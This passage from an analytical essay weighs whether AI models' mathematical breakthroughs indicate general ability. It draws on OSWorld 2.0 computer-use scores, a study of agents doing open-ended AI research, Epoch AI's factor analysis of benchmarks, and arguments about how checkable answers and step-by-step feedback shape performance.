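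ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems in life. Their format had also been public for months, so developers could have trained on similar games. Even so, solving unfamiliar games efficiently, which Deep Blue could not do at all, is close to what "general problem-solving ability" means.

### Ordinary computer work

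Results differ on longer tasks with less tidy rules. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents 108 tasks that resemble real office, creative and technical work and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through an email account and a bank account, responding to a new email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

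Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, whereas the partial score also gives credit for unfinished work. These are the best results for four models on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, as of 23 November:

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 per cent | 54.8 per cent |
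| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 per cent | 62.7 per cent |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3 per cent | 69.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 per cent | 77.7 per cent |

Opus 5's two scores imply that it earned about 60 per cent of the credit on the tasks it did not finish (0.443 + 0.557 × 0.60 ≈ 0.777), so it usually got well into a task before going wrong. These figures are approximate, because another Opus 5 run with the same settings completed 31.4 per cent of the tasks.

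Astra has no comparable figure for full completion. OpenAI calls it the world's best computer-use model and reports 72.6 per cent, but the leaderboard site Steel.dev notes that this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 per cent of tasks in full, but on a modified version of the test.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents rarely failed at clicking, typing or writing code. Instead, they lost track of constraints in the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final checks. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Among the longest tasks, the share they fully completed fell almost to zero.

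These failures are stronger evidence of uneven ability than a low score on a test that most people would also fail. Sol solved a conjecture that had been open for about fifty years, yet completed only about a quarter of a set of tasks that a skilled computer user can do in an afternoon. The gap is closing, though. The best score was 20.6 per cent in June and had more than doubled by November.

The designers of each test decide how hard to make it, so percentages from different tests can't be compared directly. Snorkel AI's site lists Astra first on a test of scientific computing, with 68.1 per cent, and on a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, with 15.8 per cent. Scores from skilled people on both tests would allow a meaningful comparison of Astra's ability in the two fields.

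### Research without a fixed target

Research in AI is a closer comparison with mathematical research, because it also requires choosing what to try and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The original authors gave no hints, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

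The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. An AI reviewer they consulted rejected every draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.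 They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with Sol in its own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. Sol's success on the cycle double cover conjecture makes this the clearest case of one model succeeding at hard mathematics and failing at research elsewhere. By contrast, the OpenAI model that refuted the unit distance conjecture tried many approaches before finding one that worked.

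This case is limited evidence because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. A rejection is also weak evidence that a system lacks general ability, because most people could not write an acceptable AI research paper either. The agents' failure to decide what evidence would answer the question is more telling, because they had the necessary technical skills.

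OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents by how long each task would take a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The figure shows that agents often had help, but not how much they needed it. A researcher may step in out of impatience, and one short correction counts as an intervention. OpenAI's staff also redirected agents during the Navier–Stokes effort, so intervention happens in mathematics too. But the unit distance proof needed no intervention, and most of the models in these six months were older than Astra.

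### Whether scores rise together

Uneven scores could still reflect a single underlying ability along with some specialised skills. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on a mathematics test, 30, 50 and 70 on a coding test, and 10, 30 and 50 on a test of office work. You can predict all nine scores from each model's overall level and the difficulty of each test. Statisticians call this overall level a common factor. If the third model instead scored 70 on mathematics and 40 on office work, the models' overall levels would still predict most of the scores, but you would need a second number for each model's relative strength in mathematics.

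Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this idea to benchmark scores from 2025, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounts for about half of the variance in scores. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight in it, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, has the smallest weight of the twelve listed, at 0.19, compared with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science questions. This may only be because most models then solved so few Tier 4 problems that their scores hardly differed.

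The second combination contrasts multi-step tasks with mathematics. Simulated office work has a weight of 0.42 and the original OSWorld 0.35, while Tier 4 has a weight of −0.26 and two tests of visual understanding also have negative weights. So among models with the same overall level, those that were better at long tasks with tools tended to be worse at the hardest mathematics. The five models at the office-work end were all versions of Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" of the title, and GPT-5 was at the other end. This combination was only borderline statistically significant, so the pattern could partly be chance.

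Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A year later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but both explanations allow for such an improvement.

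The common factor may also be partly an effect of time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. On a separate page, Epoch AI reports that the median correlation between the rankings of models on two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span many years, because an early model ranks below a recent one on nearly any test.

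Researchers disagree on how many factors underlie language models' performance. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one analysis that found a single factor and another that found three. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe how abilities correlate, not how many there are. A model could therefore be good at many things without a single ability underlying them all.

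A common factor that explains half of the variance weakly supports the practical reading, because models that are strong in mathematics are usually strong elsewhere too. It gives the strict reading little support, because a model could still be exceptional at mathematics and ordinary at something else. Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and see whether the common factor predicts the scores. ARC-AGI-3 was fairly close to such a benchmark when it was new, and Sol did much worse on it than its mathematical performance would have suggested, though partly because of the settings.

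### Answers that a machine can check

Some writers think success in mathematics is bound to be a poor guide to success elsewhere, because the world lacks axioms and checkable answers. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives the example of the Prussian legal code of 1794, which tried to cover every possible situation in more than 17,000 articles. It left technical terms undefined, so readers had to consult the older Roman law, and judges had to use their own interpretation where the code had no answer. Kucharski argues that many important decisions have no provably right answer. Even when building a statistical model, people have to decide which assumptions they can defend.

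The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, compares mathematics to chess. Both follow formal rules, so he thinks machines that apply rules step by step were bound to master both. Other sciences depend on experiments, and nobody can derive the existence of mountains or societies from axioms. Scientists have to encounter such things before they can ask questions about them, and Frank thinks current AI is bad at this kind of understanding.

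Frank's comparison understates the difficulty of mathematics, which has no finite list of legal moves. His point about experiments is sound, but it applies to people too. A brilliant physicist who had never seen any data could not deduce the existence of mountains either. Frank's point therefore shows that science needs observations, not that the models lack general ability. Kucharski's point also applies to people, because if a question about fairness has no provable answer, a generally intelligent person can't prove one.

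The models may perform so unevenly because developers can check and reward a correct proof much more easily than a wise decision. In an interview with Scientific American about the 2025 Olympiad, a member of OpenAI's team said that the tasks that matter for general intelligence "won’t be easy to judge as correct or not".

People often argue that much valuable work outside mathematics can also be checked, and Yudkowsky's claim about tasks that people can definitely test rests on the same point. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in AI research where agents have beaten human experts. The agents made a small language model train faster, used weaker models to train a stronger one, and improved the program that runs automated experiments. In each case a computer could score the result. Programs that improve chips, schedules or software can work the same way, without any axioms about the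 world.

But a check at the end is not enough. OSWorld 2.0 awards almost 90 per cent of its points by inspecting files and the state of programs, and the best model still fails more than half of the tasks. The agent gets no feedback from the scorer while it works, whereas a prover can check every step in Lean. The agent's errors therefore compound, as they do for a prover without feedback. An agent that gets each of ten decisions right 92 per cent of the time finishes about 43 per cent of tasks, but it would finish more than 99 per cent if a checker reported every mistake immediately and allowed three independent tries at each decision. This difference in feedback could explain much of the performance gap between a long proof and a long expense claim, even if the model were equally able at both.

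Models might eventually supply some of the missing checks themselves. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human authors did. A reliable AI reviewer could guide an agent as it works, or help to train it, in areas that have no equivalent of Lean. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study can't show whether the agents' own reviewer recognises good research or simply rejects everything.
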